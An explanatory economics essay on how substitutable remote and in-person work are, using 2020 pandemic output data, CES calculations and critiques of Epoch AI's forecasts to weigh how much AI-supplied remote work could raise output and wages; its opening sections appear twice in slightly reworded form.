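# How substitutable are remote and in-person services? What the pandemic evidence can and cannot show

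## What is the elasticity of substitution, and why does AI's effect on work depend on it?

People do remote work away from the customer or the workplace, using a phone or a computer with an internet connection. In-person work needs somebody to be there. Most services were in person until the spring of 2020, when a large part of them went online within weeks. Doctors saw patients by video, schools taught over the internet and office staff worked from home. Economists have since used that episode to study how well remote work can replace in-person work, which they usually express as one number, the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma). Forecasts of what AI will do to output, jobs and wages depend heavily on this number, because AI can take on work at a screen far more easily than work that requires a physical body.

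When a doctor's visit moves to video, a patient with a rash holds her arm up to a camera instead of sitting in an examining room. The doctor, the complaint and ideally the prescription stay the same, and only the delivery mode changes. The mode elasticity is σ between the remote and in-person versions of the same service. Here, it measures how readily patients and insurers would swap office visits for video visits if video became a little cheaper. It may be high for a rash, but it is probably close to zero for a lump that the doctor has to feel.

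The forecasts need a different number, the task elasticity, which is σ between tasks that people can do remotely and tasks that they cannot, in producing total output. A hospital, for example, has tasks that anyone with the right training can do from home, such as reading a scan or writing up notes, and tasks that nobody can do over a video link, such as setting a bone or drawing blood. The elasticity between them determines how far a hundred times as much scan-reading would make up for a shortage of people to set bones. For the whole economy, it determines how far more accounting can replace bricklaying.

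Evidence that a service can be done remotely is easily mistaken for evidence that remote services can replace in-person ones. If an accountant gets as much done at home as at the office, that is evidence of a high mode elasticity for accounting, and so a reason to count accounting among the remote tasks. But it is very little evidence about what would happen in an economy with a hundred times the accounting and the same number of bricklayers. Some replacement would happen even there, because households can spend less on new walls and more on tax advice, and builders can use better planning to waste fewer hours on site. A study of accountants working from home doesn't measure how much, which is an empirical question.

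### What σ measures

The elasticity of substitution, σ, is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs that buyers use when the inputs' relative price changes by 1%. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of the economic models, explain it through a buyer who wants as much output as possible from a fixed budget. If remote work becomes 1% cheaper relative to in-person work and the buyer raises the ratio of remote to in-person work by 2% in response, σ is 2. At σ = 0 the buyer keeps the same ratio at any prices, as with left and right shoes. As σ grows towards infinity, the buyer approaches buying only the cheaper input.

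For AI it helps to read the definition backwards. AI adds to the quantity of remote work, and the price then has to adjust. For every 1% rise in the ratio of remote to in-person work, the relative price of remote work falls by 1/σ percent. At σ = 0.5 the price falls by 2%, so the suppliers of remote work sell more of it and still end up with a smaller part of total income. At σ = 2 the price falls by only half a percent and their part grows. The dividing line is σ = 1. Inputs with σ above 1 are substitutes, and inputs with σ below 1 are complements. (Some economists use "complements" more loosely, for any two inputs where having more of one makes the other more productive. Trammell and Korinek do so early in their paper. In that sense almost everything is a complement.)

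Matthew Barnett of Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, gave two historical cases in a 2025 article. Farming became far more productive but shrank to 1–2% of US output, because food and other goods are complements and people do not want unlimited food. By contrast, powered looms and spinning machines made British textiles cheap, and the industry grew into a key part of the economy.

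### A worked example

To get from σ to a forecast of output, economists commonly use the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function, a formula for output from two or more inputs in which σ is the same at every mix of inputs:

Y = [αR^ρ + (1−α)N^ρ]^(1/ρ), with σ = 1/(1−ρ)

- Y is total output.
- R is the quantity of remote work and N the quantity of in-person work.
- α (alpha) is the weight on remote work. If we choose units so that R and N both equal 1 at the start, α is also the share of income that remote work earns at the start.
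- ρ (rho) is σ in another form. It is negative when σ is below 1, zero at σ = 1 and positive when σ is above 1.

Suppose AI multiplies remote work by 100 while in-person work stays the same. This treats a unit of AI work as equal to a unit of a remote worker's work, a large assumption that needs its own evidence. Set α to 0.34, the value Epoch AI uses for the share of remote tasks. At σ = 0.5, ρ is −1, so the remote term is 0.34 × 1/100 = 0.0034. Adding 0.66 for in-person work gives 0.6634, and raising that to the power −1 shows that output rises from 1 to 1.51.

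Wages follow from the same formula. In a competitive market, employers pay each input its marginal product, the extra output that one more unit brings. The in-person wage is therefore (1−α)(Y/N)^(1/σ), and the remote wage is α(Y/R)^(1/σ). Since N stays at 1, the in-person wage is proportional to Y^(1/σ). Each figure below is a multiple of its starting level, except the income share, which starts at 34%.

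| σ | Output | Remote work's share of income | In-person wage | Remote wage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1.51 | 0.5% | 2.27 | 0.0002 |
| 1 | 4.79 | 34% | 4.79 | 0.048 |
| 2 | 16.5 | 84% | 4.06 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 31.2 | 97% | 1.41 | 0.89 |

(At σ = 1 the formula would divide by zero. Its limit there is Y = R^α × N^(1−α), which gives the second row.)

In the top row, a hundred times as much remote work raises output by half. A thousandfold increase would bring output to 1.514 times its original level, and an infinite one to only 1.515, because the remote term shrinks toward zero and leaves only the in-person term. In-person work has become the bottleneck, the input that limits output however abundant the others are. With the hundredfold increase, the in-person wage more than doubles, while the remote wage falls to about 1/4,400 of its original level because one more unit of remote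 work adds almost nothing.

In the bottom row, where σ = 10, output rises 31-fold and the remote wage falls by only 11%, but the owners of the AI collect nearly all the income. Remote work accounts for 97% of that income, and AI does 99 of every 100 units of remote work. Adding up what people earn in both kinds of work, I get only 1.2 times the original total. At σ = 0.5 people earn 1.5 times the original total, which is almost all of output. They do best in the middle rows, earning 3.2 times the original total at σ = 1 and 2.8 times at σ = 2.

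## What is the elasticity of substitution, and why does AI's effect on work depend on it?

People do remote work away from the customer or the workplace, by phone or over the internet, while in-person work requires someone to be there. Before 2020, most services were in person by default. In spring 2020, a large share of them moved online within weeks, as doctors saw patients by video, schools taught over the internet and office staff worked from home. Economists have since used that shift to study how well remote work can replace in-person work. They usually express the answer as one number, the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma). Forecasts of AI's effect on output, jobs and wages depend heavily on this number, because AI can take on work at a screen far more easily than work that requires a body.

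Suppose a patient with a rash sees her doctor by video instead of in the office. The doctor, the complaint and, ideally, the prescription stay the same, and only the delivery mode changes. The mode elasticity is σ between the remote and in-person versions of the same service. Here it measures how readily patients and insurers would swap office visits for video visits if video became a little cheaper. It may be high for a rash, but it is probably close to zero for a lump that the doctor has to feel.

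The forecasts depend on a different number, the task elasticity, which is σ between tasks that people can do remotely and tasks that they cannot, in producing total output. A hospital, for example, has tasks that nobody can do over a video link, such as setting a bone or drawing blood, and tasks that anyone with the right training can do from home, such as reading a scan or writing up notes. For the hospital, the question is how far a hundred times as much scan-reading would make up for a shortage of people to set bones. For the whole economy, it is whether more accounting can replace bricklaying.

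The two elasticities are easy to confuse. If an accountant gets as much done at home as at the office, that is evidence of a high mode elasticity for accounting, and so a reason to count accounting among the remote tasks. It is very weak evidence about what would happen in an economy with a hundred times as much accounting and the same number of bricklayers. Some replacement would happen even there, since households can spend less on new walls and more on tax advice, and builders can use better planning to waste fewer hours on site. How much would happen is an empirical question, and a study of accountants working from home does not measure it.

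### What σ measures

The elasticity of substitution, σ, is the percentage by which buyers change the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a review of the economic models, explains it using a buyer who wants as much output as possible from a fixed budget. If remote work becomes 1% cheaper relative to in-person work and the buyer raises the ratio of remote to in-person work by 2%, σ is 2. At σ = 0, the buyer keeps the same ratio at any prices, as with left and right shoes. As σ grows towards infinity, the buyer comes to purchase only the cheaper of the two.

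For AI it helps to read the definition backwards. AI adds to the quantity of remote work, and the price then has to adjust. For every 1% rise in the ratio of remote to in-person work, the relative price of remote work falls by 1/σ percent. At σ = 0.5 the price falls by 2%, so the suppliers of remote work sell more of it and still end up with a smaller part of total income. At σ = 2 the price falls by only half a percent and their part grows. The dividing line is σ = 1. Inputs with σ above 1 are substitutes, and inputs with σ below 1 are complements. (Some economists use "complements" more loosely, for any two inputs where having more of one makes the other more productive. Trammell and Korinek do so early in their paper. In that sense almost everything is a complement.)

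In a 2025 article, Matthew Barnett of Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, gave two historical examples. Farming became vastly more productive and shrank to 1–2% of US output, as expected when σ is below 1. Powered looms and spinning machines made British textiles far cheaper to produce, but the industry grew into a key part of the economy, as expected when σ is above 1.

### A worked example

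To get from σ to a forecast of output, economists commonly use the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function, a formula for output from two or more inputs in which σ is the same at every mix of inputs:

Y = [αR^ρ + (1−α)N^ρ]^(1/ρ), with σ = 1/(1−ρ)

- Y is total output.
- R is the quantity of remote work and N the quantity of in-person work.
- α (alpha) is the weight on remote work. With units chosen so that R and N both equal 1 at the start, α is also the share of income that remote work earns at the start.
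- ρ (rho) is σ in another form. It is negative when σ is below 1, zero at σ = 1 and positive when σ is above 1.

In this example, AI multiplies remote work by 100 while in-person work stays the same. The example assumes that a unit of AI work is equivalent to a unit of human remote work, a large assumption that needs its own evidence. It sets α at 0.34, the share of remote tasks that Epoch AI uses. At σ = 0.5, ρ is −1, so the remote term is 0.34 × 1/100 = 0.0034. Adding 0.66 for in-person work gives 0.6634, and raising that to the power −1 gives an output of 1.51, up from 1.

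The same formula determines wages, because employers in a competitive market pay each input its marginal product, the extra output from one more unit. The marginal product is (1−α)(Y/N)^(1/σ) for in-person work and α(Y/R)^(1/σ) for remote work. Since N stays at 1, the in-person wage is proportional to Y^(1/σ) and the remote wage to (Y/R)^(1/σ). Each figure below is a multiple of its starting level, except the income share, which starts at 34%.

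| σ | Output | Remote work's share of income | In-person wage | Remote wage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1.51 | 0.5% | 2.27 | 0.0002 |
| 1 | 4.79 | 34% | 4.79 | 0.048 |
| 2 | 16.5 | 84% | 4.06 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 31.2 | 97% | 1.41 | 0.89 |

(At σ = 1 the formula would divide by zero. Its limit there is Y = R^α × N^(1−α), which gives the second row.)

At σ = 0.5, a hundred times as much remote work raises output by about half, and further increases hardly help. A thousandfold increase multiplies output by 1.514 and an infinite one by 1.515, because the remote term shrinks toward zero, leaving only the in-person term. In-person work becomes the bottleneck, the input that limits total output however abundant the others become. With the hundredfold increase, the in-person wage more than doubles, while the remote wage falls to about 1/4,400 of its original level because one more unit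 of something so plentiful adds almost nothing to output.

At σ = 10, output rises 31-fold and the remote wage falls by only 11%, but people receive little of the gain. Remote work earns 97% of all income and AI does 99% of that work, so the AI's owners collect nearly all the income. People's combined earnings from remote and in-person work are only 1.2 times the original total. At σ = 0.5 they are 1.5 times the original total, which is almost all of output. People earn the most in the middle rows, with 3.2 times the original total at σ = 1 and 2.8 times at σ = 2.

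The table assumes that no workers change jobs, which is unrealistic when remote pay collapses. Epoch AI instead assumes that about half of the displaced remote workers move into in-person jobs. If 34% of workers start in remote jobs and 66% in in-person jobs, this raises in-person work by about a quarter, and output at σ = 0.5 rises to 1.9 times its starting level instead of 1.5. This is why Barnett concludes that US output could double even in his pessimistic scenario. At σ = 10, the same move makes almost no difference (31.4 times the starting level instead of 31.2), because in-person work was barely limiting output.

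In this calculation, the newcomers lower in-person wages by at most about 9% at any σ in the table. The formula leaves out the buildings, vehicles and machines that a larger in-person workforce would have to share. *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (Kording and Marinescu, 2025) includes them. Its model has an "intelligence" sector, for work that people can do virtually, and a physical sector that needs physical capital as well as labour. As AI takes over intelligence tasks, workers move into the physical sector, where the stock of equipment has not grown to match. In the baseline run, wages first rise with automation and then fall. When the two sectors are easier to substitute for each other, the later fall in wages is steeper and the gain in output is larger, so the table's conflict between output and pay also appears in this richer model.

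Kording and Marinescu also think σ explains much of the disagreement between economists and AI experts. Economists who expect AI to have mild effects can justify their view by treating physical and intelligence work as complements, while AI experts who expect explosive growth can justify theirs by treating the two as substitutes.

### Where the values in use come from

Growth economists mostly favour values well below 1. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) sets σ at 0.3 between the many tasks that make up production. In its model every task is a "weak link", so output can be no larger than the output of any one task, even with infinite amounts of all the others. Growth therefore speeds up slowly even when machines do most of the work. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) also concludes that the large gains have to wait until automation has reached the vast majority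 of the weak links. With σ at 0.3 and α still at 0.34, the two-input formula above caps the gain in output at 19%, however much remote work AI supplies.

Computers are a good example. A chip today has about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, yet the share of US business income that goes to computers rose only from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since dropped to 3.0%. An elasticity of substitution (σ) below 1 predicts this pattern, in which an input becomes much more abundant and its share of income shrinks. But this example compares computers with everything else, and remote and in-person labour could behave differently.

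The other numbers have the same problem. Jones and Tonetti derive 0.3 from estimates of σ between capital and labour. Kording and Marinescu take their baseline from capital and labour in manufacturing. Barnett's pessimistic 0.5 comes from studies of food and other goods. None of these measures substitution between remote and in-person work, and the forecast ranges from a modest gain to a transformed economy depending on which one is used.

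Even a good measurement of σ would apply only to today's mix of inputs. A CES function assumes that σ stays the same with a hundred or a thousand times as much remote work. Trammell and Korinek point out that σ between capital and labour may well vary with which of the two is abundant, and they treat a constant σ as a convenient starting point. This assumption hardly matters for small changes, but for a hundredfold change it could matter more than anything else in the calculation.

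### How much work is remote?

The formula also includes α, the remote share of work, and researchers' measures of it disagree more than they seem to. The best-known figure is from the economists Dingel and Neiman, who estimated in 2020 how many US jobs people could do entirely from home. They used surveys from O\*NET, a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor that describes what nearly a thousand occupations involve, and excluded every occupation whose answers clearly ruled out working from home, such as those with daily outdoor work or heavy reliance on operating vehicles or equipment. The remaining occupations accounted for 37% of jobs and, assuming all occupations work the same hours, 46% of wages. Dingel and Neiman call this an upper bound because they ignored many features of jobs that make working from home difficult but not impossible.

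Barnett classified tasks rather than jobs. He had GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, label every task in O\*NET as remote or not, and checked a small random selection by hand. The model labelled 34% of tasks as remote. This suggests far fewer fully remote jobs than Dingel and Neiman found, because a job counts towards their 37% only if a person can do all of it at home. Most jobs mix both kinds of task, so if a third of tasks are remote, the share of fully remote jobs should be much lower than a third. In Barnett's data, only about 13% of occupations have all of their five most important tasks in the remote group, and 18% have all of their top three.

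Epoch AI attributes the difference to the purposes of the two exercises. Dingel and Neiman wanted to know what could carry on during a lockdown, when people accept a worse version of a service because the alternative is nothing. Barnett wanted to know what an AI agent with a computer might soon take over, and used ordinary standards. For example, Dingel and Neiman's method classes 98% of the 8.8 million US teachers as able to work from home. They thought this sensible when so many schools were teaching remotely, but classing teachers as unable to work from home would cut the 37% by about five percentage points. Kording and Marinescu do class classroom teaching, along with surgery and live courtroom advocacy, as mental work that still requires physical presence. So the mode elasticity does affect the forecasts, through α, because whether teaching counts as remote depends on how good a substitute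 an online lesson is.

*Supply and demand shocks in the COVID-19 pandemic* (2020) scores each of 740 occupations by the proportion of its work activities that people can do at home, rather than classing each one as either remote or not. It also cites a late March 2020 survey of US and UK residents, in which the share of tasks that could be done at home ranged from around 20% to 70% across occupations.

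Nestoriak and Oh (2025), in *What Makes Work from Home Work?*, used a US Bureau of Labor Statistics survey that asks employers whether workers in a given job may regularly do its main function off site. Between 2018 and 2022, employers said 11.4% of workers could. Even in the occupations where telework is most common, employers reported it for only about two thirds of jobs, so people with the same job title may differ in whether they are allowed to telework. The survey leaves out arrangements that employers regarded as temporary, which lowers the figure. A household survey that counted people teleworking found 17.9% in September 2022.

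Uncertainty about α affects the forecast much less than uncertainty about σ. If remote work starts with 46% of income, as Dingel and Neiman's wage figure suggests, a hundredfold increase in remote work multiplies output by 1.8 at σ = 0.5 and by 43 at σ = 10. With a starting share of 34%, the multiples were 1.5 and 31. The 46% is arguably the better kind of number to use, because α is a share of income and the 34% is a count of tasks.

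### Why 2020 looked like a chance to measure σ

To measure σ, researchers need the mix of remote and in-person work to change, ideally for reasons unrelated to how productive each kind of work is. The mix had barely changed for decades, and in 2018, according to the time-use survey that Dingel and Neiman cite, fewer than a quarter of full-time US workers did any work at home on an average day. Those who did spent well under half of their working hours there. Then the pandemic moved a very large group of people home at once. Kording and Marinescu cite an estimate that 60% of workers could telework at its height. Because a virus and the rules to contain it caused the shift, it looked like a natural experiment, an event outside the researcher's control that changes people's circumstances in a way that can reveal an effect. Barnett treated it as one and inferred from the modest fall in US output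 that σ is far above 1.

Dingel and Neiman had been more careful in 2020, warning that their 37% did not translate into a share of output. One reason was that people may get more or less done at home than at work. The other was that there are probably important complementarities between the jobs that can move home and the jobs that cannot. The first reason concerns relative productivity per hour, and the second concerns the task elasticity. Both affect output during a lockdown, so the change in total output alone cannot show how much each one contributed.

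## What does the fall in output in 2020 say about the elasticity?

Barnett argues that σ is high because output fell less in 2020 than it would have if remote and in-person work were strong complements. In that case, sending people home would have left in-person tasks undone, the gaps would have held up everyone else, and output would have collapsed. In the spring of 2020, about a third of US workers switched to working from home, and output fell by about 9%, less than many economists had predicted. Millions of people also stopped working altogether, and Barnett suggests in an article for Epoch AI that their absence may account for most of the fall. If so, the move home reduced output very little. He infers that σ is far above 1, at least for the third or more of tasks that could be done from home.

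He adds that urban economists usually explain high wages in big cities by the benefits of meeting face to face. A sudden end to most meetings should therefore have cut productivity sharply, but the data show no such drop.

Barnett also estimated σ by fitting the CES formula to US data since 2008 on output and on the numbers of remote and other workers. The best fit was σ = 12.9. He warns that this estimate should be taken with "a huge grain of salt", because the model is not very robust and covers one country over a short period. He rounds it down to 10 for his optimistic forecast.

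### Do the official figures bear him out?

The figure for the fall in output is correct. FRED's *Real Gross Domestic Product* (2025), a series from the database of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, shows output falling 9.2%, from $20,985 billion in the last quarter of 2019 to $19,057 billion in the second quarter of 2020, at annual rates and in 2017 dollars. By the third quarter output was 2.1% below its starting level, and by early 2021 it was above that level.

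The figure of a third of workers is also right. In May 2020, 35.4% of employed Americans told the Census Bureau's interviewers that they were working at home because of the virus (The Japan Times, 2020). Dey's *Teleworking and lost work during the pandemic* gives 33%. Both figures exclude people who already worked at home. Before the pandemic, they made up between 5.7% and over 20% of workers, depending on whether a survey counted only those who worked mainly at home.

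Barnett's claim about lost jobs also holds up. Based on the quarterly indexes in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Output down 11.2 percent, hours worked down 13.6 percent from 2019* (2020), businesses outside farming cut their output by 12.4% and their hours of work by 14.5% between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020, so output per hour rose by about 2.4%. Some of that rise probably came from a change in the mix of jobs. If the jobs lost were mostly in restaurants, hotels and shops, where output per hour is low, the average would rise even if nobody got more done. But hours fell enough to leave no large loss of output for the move to working from home to explain.

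The industry figures are consistent with this. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA, 2020) reports that 20 of 22 industry groups contributed to the fall in output in the second quarter. The other two, the federal government and finance and insurance, grew. Much of the work in finance and insurance can be done remotely.

### Two ways to count remote work

The facts are sound, but Barnett uses two different definitions of remote work. In his forecast, R is the 34% of tasks that people could do from home, while in his estimate of σ, R is the number of people who were working from home at the time. An accountant who moved from the office to her kitchen table in March 2020 therefore switched from in-person to remote work in the estimate. By the forecast's definition, her tasks were already remote, because she could have done them at home in 2019.

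A rough calculation with the CES formula shows how much this matters. The middle column below counts people by where they work. It assumes that the share at home rises from 6% to 40%, that nobody loses a job, and that the 2019 split was the most productive one. The right-hand column counts jobs by whether they can be done at home. It assumes that the jobs that can start with 46% of income, and that employment falls by 7.9% in those jobs and by 21.2% in all others. Those were the actual falls between February and April 2020, according to *Ability to work from home*, a Bureau of Labor Statistics article.

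| σ | Fall in output, counting people by location | Fall in output, counting jobs by type |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 32.5% | 15.6% |
| 1 | 26.5% | 15.3% |
| 2 | 17.9% | 15.2% |
| 5 | 8.7% | 15.1% |
| 10 | 4.6% | 15.1% |

In the middle column, output depends strongly on σ, and a fall of 9.2% implies a σ a little under 5. If lost jobs explain most of the fall, the implied σ is higher, and if they explain all of it, σ is infinite. This is a simplified version of Barnett's reasoning. But the σ in this column is the mode elasticity, which measures how easily accountants at home can replace accountants at the office.

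In the right-hand column, which covers the task elasticity, raising σ from 0.5 to 10 changes the fall in output by only half a percentage point, far less than the uncertainty about everything else that happened that spring. All of the column's figures are bigger than the actual fall, probably because April was the worst month and the lost jobs paid less than average. Changing σ makes so little difference because, when inputs shrink a little, output falls by roughly the sum of each input's percentage loss times its share of income, whatever σ is. The elasticity matters only when the two percentage losses differ, and for small changes its effect grows with the square of the difference. The ratio of in-person to remote jobs fell by about 14% in 2020, but Barnett's forecast depends on what happens when it falls by 99%.

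The fall in output in 2020 is decent evidence that many people can do their jobs from home with little loss of productivity, but almost no evidence on whether more of their work can make up for a shortage of bricklayers.

### Barnett's alternative reading

Barnett grants that the loss in output may have been small because people can do a very large share of tasks remotely, even if σ is not especially high. On this account, people normally commuted for a modest gain in productivity, though much of their work never needed an office. Some evidence supports this. *Ability to work from home* put about 45% of US employment in occupations where telework is feasible. The share of people who worked at home before the pandemic was much smaller.

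He then argues that it hardly matters which account is right, because AI has a very large effect on output either way. If σ is high, AI's remote work can replace a lot of in-person work, and if the remote share is large instead, AI can take over a large part of the economy directly.

The table below tests this with the CES formula. It holds σ at 0.5, multiplies remote work by 100 and varies remote work's initial share of income. The last column assumes, as Barnett does, that half of the displaced remote workers take in-person jobs.

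| Remote share at the start | Output, nobody changes jobs | Output, half of the displaced move |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 34% | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| 46% | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| 60% | 2.5 | 4.3 |

The 60% remote share in the bottom row is deliberately high, well above the 37% and 45% of jobs that the studies of occupations class as possible from home. Even so, output in that row rises only about fourfold, while at σ = 10 it rises 31-fold with a remote share of just 34%. For output to rise tenfold at σ = 0.5, remote work would have to account for about three quarters of all income at the start.

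Barnett is right if the conclusion is only that output would more than double, and a larger remote share does make that more likely. But it isn't enough to support the tenfold rise that he thinks probable. The two accounts also differ on who gets the income. If σ is low, people in in-person jobs end up with almost all of it, and if σ is high, the owners of the AI do.

### Evidence from other inputs

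Barnett doubted the pandemic output figures because a video appointment may be worse than a visit to the clinic, and official statistics may miss the difference. Partly for this reason, he also looked for pairs of inputs that resemble remote and in-person work and for which economists have already estimated σ.

His main proxy is skilled and unskilled labour because, he argues, remote work uses the brain and tends to need a degree. He cites a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of earlier studies, that covers 682 estimates from 72 studies, most of them between 1 and 3. The meta-analysis also found signs that journals favour low estimates, and correcting for this suggests a true value nearer 4.

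Skilled work and remote work overlap only partly. In August 2020, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, 44% of employed graduates aged 25 and over had teleworked because of the pandemic in the previous four weeks, compared with 3% of workers in that age group who had not finished high school. Nurses, surgeons and teachers are skilled, but their jobs are largely in person. A σ of 4 between graduates and others could reflect graduates doing physical work better, which an AI without a body cannot do.

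Barnett used food and all other goods as a pessimistic case, since no amount of housing or transport feeds a starving person. Studies often set σ for that pair at around 0.5, which he treats as a lower bound. The bound is shaky because Anand and colleagues (2015), whom he cites, assumed values of roughly 0.34 to 0.6 rather than measuring them, in a paper on how central banks in developing countries should target inflation.

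With an elasticity (σ) between 0.5 and 10, Barnett's forecasts for fully automated remote work range from a doubling of US output to more than a tenfold increase. Over a decade, that would mean growth of about 7% to more than 25% a year. Both forecasts assume 100 to 1,000 times as many remote workers as now, which he puts at tens of billions of digital workers. The number of digital workers is uncertain. One of the reports listed in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, from October 2026, estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once on frontier models, or billions on efficient open ones.

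### Objections to the estimate

Soon after Barnett's article came out, a critic published a detailed reply that made two objections to the evidence and one to the theory.

The first complaint about the evidence is that the tasks that moved online were the easiest to move, so their success tells us little about the tasks that stayed. The table of job types above shows this selection. Bricklayers, for example, did not move online in 2020. They either kept working on site or stopped, and most in-person workers kept working. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, 49.8 million people in May could not work, or worked fewer hours, because their employer had closed or lost business. Despite this enormous disruption, most hospitals, warehouses and food shops kept running, so the evidence from 2020 does not show what abundant remote work is worth without them.

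The critic's other complaint is that government spending kept output from falling further. The Congressional Budget Office, in *The Effects of Pandemic-Related Legislation on Output*, estimated that four laws passed in March and April 2020 would raise that year's output by 4.7%. Without them, the fall by the second quarter might have been about 13% instead of 9%. That would lower the implied σ from nearly 5 to about 3 when people are counted by location, as in the middle column of the first table. This correction is probably too large for the second quarter, because the Office expected social distancing to weaken the effect of the money in the middle of the year.

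σ describes what an economy can produce from given inputs, whereas stimulus cheques raise what people buy. If the cheques raised output in 2020, output was below what the available workers could have produced, so we cannot infer the production function from its level.

### How a high σ can fall

The theoretical objection would stand even if Barnett had measured σ perfectly. An elasticity describes how inputs trade off near their current mix. The CES formula assumes the elasticity is the same for every mix, and Barnett's forecast applies it to as much as 1,000 times the current amount of remote work.

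The critic built a small model to show what can go wrong. It has two kinds of firm, accountants and bricklayers. Accounting firms use mostly remote work and bricklaying firms mostly in-person work, but each needs some of both. An accountant has to count the stock in a client's warehouse, and a builder has to order materials. Consumers buy from both. Two elasticities then matter:

- θc measures how readily consumers swap accounting for bricklaying when one gets cheaper.
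- θf measures how readily each firm swaps remote for in-person work in its own production.

The economy's overall σ between remote and in-person work is a weighted average of them:

σ = w·θc + (1 − w)·θf, with w = s(1−s)(a−b)² / [α(1−α)]

Here s is accounting's share of spending, a and b are the remote shares of costs in accounting and in bricklaying, and α is the remote share for the economy as a whole. The weight w is large when the two firms use very different mixes of remote and in-person work. If both used the same mix, cheaper remote work would lower both prices equally, so consumers would have no reason to switch and w would be zero.

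The critic then compared versions that all start with σ close to 10. In each, accounting has 34% of spending.

| Version | Remote share of costs (accounting, bricklaying) | θc | θf | σ at the start | Output with far more remote work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant σ | 99%, 1% | 10 | 10 | 10 | about 300 times |
| Rigid firms | 99%, 1% | 10 | 0.01 | 9.56 | about 50 times |
| Rigid firms with similar mixes | 75%, 25% | 44 | 0.01 | 10.14 | about 2.3 times |

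A researcher who observed only a modest shift to remote work would measure σ of about 10 in all of these economies, and so could not tell them apart.

They separate because w changes as remote work becomes cheaper. Because θf is far below 1, a firm spends a smaller share of its budget on remote work as the price falls. Eventually both firms spend almost everything on in-person work, so further price cuts for remote work no longer change the price of accounting relative to bricklaying. The weight w shrinks towards zero, and σ drops from about 10 towards θf, passing 1 on the way.

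The figure of 2.3 in the bottom row is easy to reconstruct. At the start, accounting firms use about 15% of all in-person work and supply 34% of output. Suppose remote work becomes so plentiful that only in-person work holds either firm back. Consumers in this version are almost indifferent between the two products, so all the in-person workers end up in accounting, which now has nearly seven times as many of them. Its output rises nearly sevenfold, and 0.34 times 6.8 is about 2.3. More remote work adds nothing after that. (The weights in this version give remote work 42% of income at the start, not the 34% that the critic states. Choosing weights that do give 34% moves the ceiling to about 2.6.)

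This proves that a high σ today is compatible with a low ceiling, but not that a low ceiling is likely. A θc of 44 implausibly means that consumers would abandon bricklaying almost entirely over a small difference in price. The critic needed that value to get a starting σ of 10 with firms this rigid. With a more reasonable θc of 10, output still rises 50-fold, although accounting firms are then, oddly, 99% remote.

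Most estimates of the real elasticities are very low. The benchmark calibration in Baqaee and Farhi (2019) uses 0.9 for consumers substituting between industries, 0.5 for firms replacing goods bought from other firms with labour and capital, and 0.001 for firms replacing one bought good with another. Atalay (2017), a common reference point, also found values close to zero for US industries substituting among the inputs they buy from one another. The critic notes that such elasticities are notoriously hard to measure. These estimates also describe purchases between industries, not remote and in-person work, and firms substitute more when they have years to redesign what they do.

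Still, an average of numbers that are all below 1 must be below 1. If these calibrations are even roughly right for remote work, σ is already low, rather than high now and about to fall. Barnett's 12.9 must then be an estimate of something else, probably the mode elasticity.

The constant-σ assumption can also fail in the opposite direction. In the model of Jones and Tonetti, σ between tasks is fixed and low, but machines can take over tasks from people. Once the set of automated tasks adjusts, the elasticity between capital and labour as a whole no longer equals the σ between tasks. Similarly, builders could make walls in a factory with few workers on site, or clinics could redesign a visit so that less of it needs a doctor in the room. The critic's firms have fixed recipes, so they can't make such changes.

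### Bottlenecks in newer work on growth

Jones and Tonetti's paper is the most developed account of how low elasticities slow down an AI boom. They estimate that freezing the set of automated tasks at its 1950 level would have removed 87% of the growth in total factor productivity (output for given amounts of labour and capital) in the US private business sector between 1950 and 2023. Machines improved quickly throughout, but if no more tasks had been automated, the tasks that people still did would soon have limited growth. Jones and Tonetti call one step of this estimate "heroic" because they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks had been automated.

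They then ran the model forward. Automation produces ideas, which produce more automation, so growth accelerates in every run. If AI continues the broad pattern of the past, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, output explodes, but not until around 2060, when the last weak links have gone. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blog post prompted by a talk by Jones, notes that growth in the fastest scenario reaches 13% a year by 2040. The blogger expects at least 30% by then, mainly because of earlier automation than Jones assumes.

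In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey objects more specifically that Jones and Tonetti's model has one stock of ideas that raises productivity across all tasks at once. In practice, Coey argues, the most valuable inventions are those that ease the current bottleneck, so companies will aim their research there. This seems right to me about incentives, but a strong incentive to solve a problem doesn't make it easy to solve. Care homes and building sites have been expensive for decades, and robots still do little of the work in either.

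*O-Ring Automation*, a paper whose abstract appeared on the economics blog Marginal Revolution (2026), questions whether a fixed elasticity between tasks is the right way to model automation. In its model, output depends on the quality of each of a worker's tasks multiplied together, so one bad step spoils the product. When a machine takes over some tasks, the worker has more time for the others and does them better. Automating one task therefore changes the return to automating the next, and a firm may do best to automate several together or none. Labour income can rise under partial automation because the machines make the remaining human tasks more valuable.

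Sources also disagree about what people would buy if they were much richer. *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit*, a forum post, argues that spending shifts towards things like semiconductors and medical devices, whose cost comes more from research and design than from physical labour. If so, consumers' own choices would make physical labour less of a bottleneck. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) describes the opposite tendency. Corn costs about 10 cents a pound at the farm, but a one-pound bag of corn chips costs about $4 because transport, processing, packaging and shops still need people. Americans also spend several times more on restaurant meals than on computers. History so far favours this second view, though no past technology made design work nearly free.

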